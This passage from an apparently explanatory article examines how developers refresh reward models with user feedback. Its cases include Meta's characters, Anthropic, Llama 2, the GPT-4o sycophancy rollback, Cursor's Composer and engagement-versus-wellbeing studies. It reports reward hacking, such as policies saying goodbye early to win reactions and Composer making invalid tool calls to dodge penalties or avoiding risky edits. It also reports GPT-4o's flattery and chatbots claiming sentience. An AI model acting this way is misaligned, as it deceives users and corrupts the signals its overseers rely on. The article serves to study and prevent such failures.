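| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +11.2% |
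| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +5.0% |

The evidence for this limit is weak. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 stayed within it, but version 14 exceeded it, with a win rate of 68.1 percent on user traffic, and still did well. The limit would also have blocked version 11, one of the most successful releases.

The gap between the two win rates is a better warning sign here. It was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version after the launch. One clear failure is not enough to set an exact threshold reliably, but other developers could also check win rates on prompts from two separate sources.

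### Recent prompts and new features

Some of Meta's gains came from updating the prompts used in policy training. Nie and colleagues trained two policies from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's traffic and one on prompts from earlier versions. In an A/B test, the policy trained on recent prompts produced 10.6 percent more engagement depth and 1.6 percent more engagement breadth than the other.

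A prompt in this system includes the conversation so far, so old prompts contain replies written by old versions of the policy. Recent prompts are closer to what the policy and the reward model will encounter next. Collecting them requires no new preference labels and avoids the unstable weights that can make importance weighting unreliable. The evidence for the gain is a single A/B test with no reported confidence interval, so its exact size is uncertain.

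The developers first looked for difficult prompts by choosing those with low average reward scores, but this selected four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations. The scores were not comparable across prompts, and long conversations got lower scores regardless of quality. The developers then switched to prompts whose candidate responses had widely varying scores. This variation stays the same if all of a prompt's scores are shifted up or down by the same amount.

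Generating images on request raised engagement breadth by 1.7 percent in version 9. Version 10, which also generated images unprompted, raised it by another 2.1 percent, but that version included other improvements too.

A policy's style can change for reasons other than the reward model. In one experiment, the developers removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns. Retraining the reward model would not have fixed this, so the developers also clean the prompts.

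### Earlier refreshes at Anthropic and Meta

Developers regularly refreshed preference models before Meta's characters existed. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a cycle, typically weekly, in Anthropic's 2022 work and Meta's Llama 2, in which crowdworkers compared responses from fresh models.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's preference models were least reliable at high scores, where they had little data. The researchers therefore used their best policies to generate new responses for people to compare, mixed the new comparisons with the old ones, and retrained both the preference models and the policies. They also deployed several versions of the policy at once, because responses from a single trained policy tend to be too similar.

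A follow-up experiment tested whether the new data was better or there was just more of it. One preference model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons from the original data. Another was trained on the same number, split equally among the original data, responses that a preference model had selected as the best of several, and responses from newly trained policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed-data preference model. A developer with a fixed labelling budget should therefore spend part of it on the current policy's responses.

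A preference model can be less accurate on newer comparisons even after training on new data. Anthropic's final model scored 74 percent on the original comparisons but 67 percent on those from the newest policies, probably because better responses are harder to tell apart.

*Llama 2* (2023) reports that its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7 percent of pairs where they had rated one response "significantly better", but on only 54.7 percent where the difference was negligible or they were unsure. A developer who compares a reward model's accuracy across months should therefore also compare how strong the annotators' preferences were.

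The Llama 2 developers warned that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade if it isn't trained on responses from the latest policy, so they collected new comparisons before each round of policy training. They also kept older public datasets in the reward model's training data. They saw no harm from doing so and thought the older data might prevent some reward hacking.

### User reactions as labels

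Users' reactions may be a cheap substitute for paid labels, but positive reactions can be rare. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for the Meta AI assistant to predict whether a response would get a "Love" reaction, a heart emoji. About 0.1 percent of responses did, and at that rate the 100,000 positive examples in the training data correspond to about 100 million responses.

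The researchers raised the share of positive examples to 10 percent for training, so the model's raw probabilities are far too high for ordinary traffic. The odds of a Love reaction were 1 to 9 in the training data and about 1 to 999 in reality, so the developer can recalibrate the predictions by dividing their odds by 111. A raw prediction of 50 percent then becomes about 0.9 percent.

Across ten versions of the assistant, the reward model's average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of Love reactions. But none of these versions had been trained directly on Love reactions, so the result doesn't show that the score remains a reliable way to compare versions once a policy optimises it.

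When Han and colleagues trained policies on the score, Love reactions rose by 9.7 percent with a small weight on it and 28 percent with a larger one. The average helpfulness score fell by about 4 and 16 percent, respectively. Users often leave a Love reaction as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The policy with the larger weight learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes at every turn. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8 percent.

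Nie and colleagues found similar biases in users' reactions to Meta's characters. Users tended not to reward an early clarifying question, even if it led to a better answer later. Reactions also varied by topic and by users' mood earlier in the conversation, so a model could predict them without evaluating the response. After these findings and the failure of version 12, the team used predicted reactions only as additional scores for choosing among candidate responses, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

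Clicks on feedback buttons also come from an unrepresentative minority. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that only 1 to 3 percent of users give explicit feedback and that these users often have extreme opinions. Users' follow-up messages provide more feedback. In a dataset of 88,920 conversations, an AI classifier found dissatisfaction in about 12 percent and satisfaction in 5 percent.

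Researchers disagree about how useful such comments are for training. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that the comments helped with short questions written by researchers but not with longer, more complex ones. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) argues that evaluation by AI judges has hidden much of the benefit. In real conversations, the paper's larger model fixed the problem a user had raised 89 percent of the time with the comment and 70 percent without it.

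When only the response written with the comment solved the problem, an AI judge preferred that response 34 percent of the time. This figure is uncertain because another AI model decided whether the problem was solved, and its decisions on real conversations agreed only weakly with a human annotator's. Still, synthetic labels may be least reliable for problems that users have to point out.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also used an AI model to separate general complaints from personal wishes. It classified only 47.9 percent of the comments as ones that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A shared reward model should not learn from personal wishes as if they were corrections. For example, a request to make a pasta recipe vegan doesn't mean the original recipe was bad.

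### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how user feedback can disrupt a reward system that had worked before. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing it on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

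An unchanged reward model can lose its influence when another reward signal gains weight. Suppose the main reward model gives an honest answer 2 points and a flattering one 1, while a model of user ratings gives them 0 and 3. If the ratings have a weight of 0.2, the honest answer scores 2 in total and the flattering one 1.6, but raising the weight to 0.5 lifts the flattering answer to 2.5, above the honest one. A developer who adds a reward signal should therefore repeat the relearning test with the full combination, even if each part has passed its own test.

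The update did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a small A/B test before release. OpenAI's A/B test measures include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in the reward, so the test couldn't be fully independent of the reward. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at the time.

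OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when A/B test results are good.

### Faster cycles in 2026

Some developers now update their policies much more often. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the coding tool Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of its Composer model every five hours. The training data therefore comes almost entirely from the current policy. In an A/B test, users kept Composer's edits 2.28 percent more often and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies.

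Fresh data didn't prevent reward hacking in Composer. The developers at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a penalty. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The developers fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. They noticed the second while monitoring the rate of edits and changed the reward. Both problems came from the rules that turned behaviour into rewards, so more data under the same rules would have reinforced the unwanted behaviour.

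Another approach keeps the reward fixed and updates everything else. *CoRe* (2026) describes a system that rewrites video-search queries and retrains every week on new user logs. The formula for building preference pairs stays the same, and a retrained version replaces the old one only if it passes several tests. The system had been running this way for more than five months. A weakness in the reward also led the system to produce overly long queries until the developers added a length penalty.

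A faulty reward can keep affecting a product after developers have removed the reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins to a reward for ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to favour responses that mentioned either creature in 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality produced only 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of those mentioning goblins.

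The habit also spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the data used to train GPT-5.5, and believes that reusing model-written responses as training examples helped spread the habit. It removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and still had the habit. A developer who retires a reward model should therefore also check any training data the model helped select.

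### Engagement and benefit

The labels and tests for Meta's characters measure engagement, because that is the company's target, but not whether the conversations are good for users. A reward model could predict engagement accurately after every update and still train the policy towards behaviour that harms people.

Measures of engagement don't always agree. In an A/B test with about 6,700 users in each group, *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) found that a new policy raised the share of users who returned after seven days by 2.6 percentage points but didn't change the total time users spent in conversation. Engagement is also a poor guide to what people say they prefer. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared four models and found that people's stated preferences and their behaviour favoured the same model only about 30 to 39 percent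 of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance.

Long conversations can be a sign of trouble. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as long on average after a message expressing romantic interest, and also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The logs come from people with unusually intense chatbot use, so the pattern may not hold for most users. But a reward model trained to predict whether users will continue a conversation could learn to favour both kinds of message.

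*Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports that sustained AI companionship predicts lower well-being through less interaction with other people. This is an association, and people who are already lonely may be more likely to seek out AI companions. A developer could test the effect directly by running a longer A/B test and surveying users in both groups, including those who have stopped using the product, about their well-being and contact with other people.
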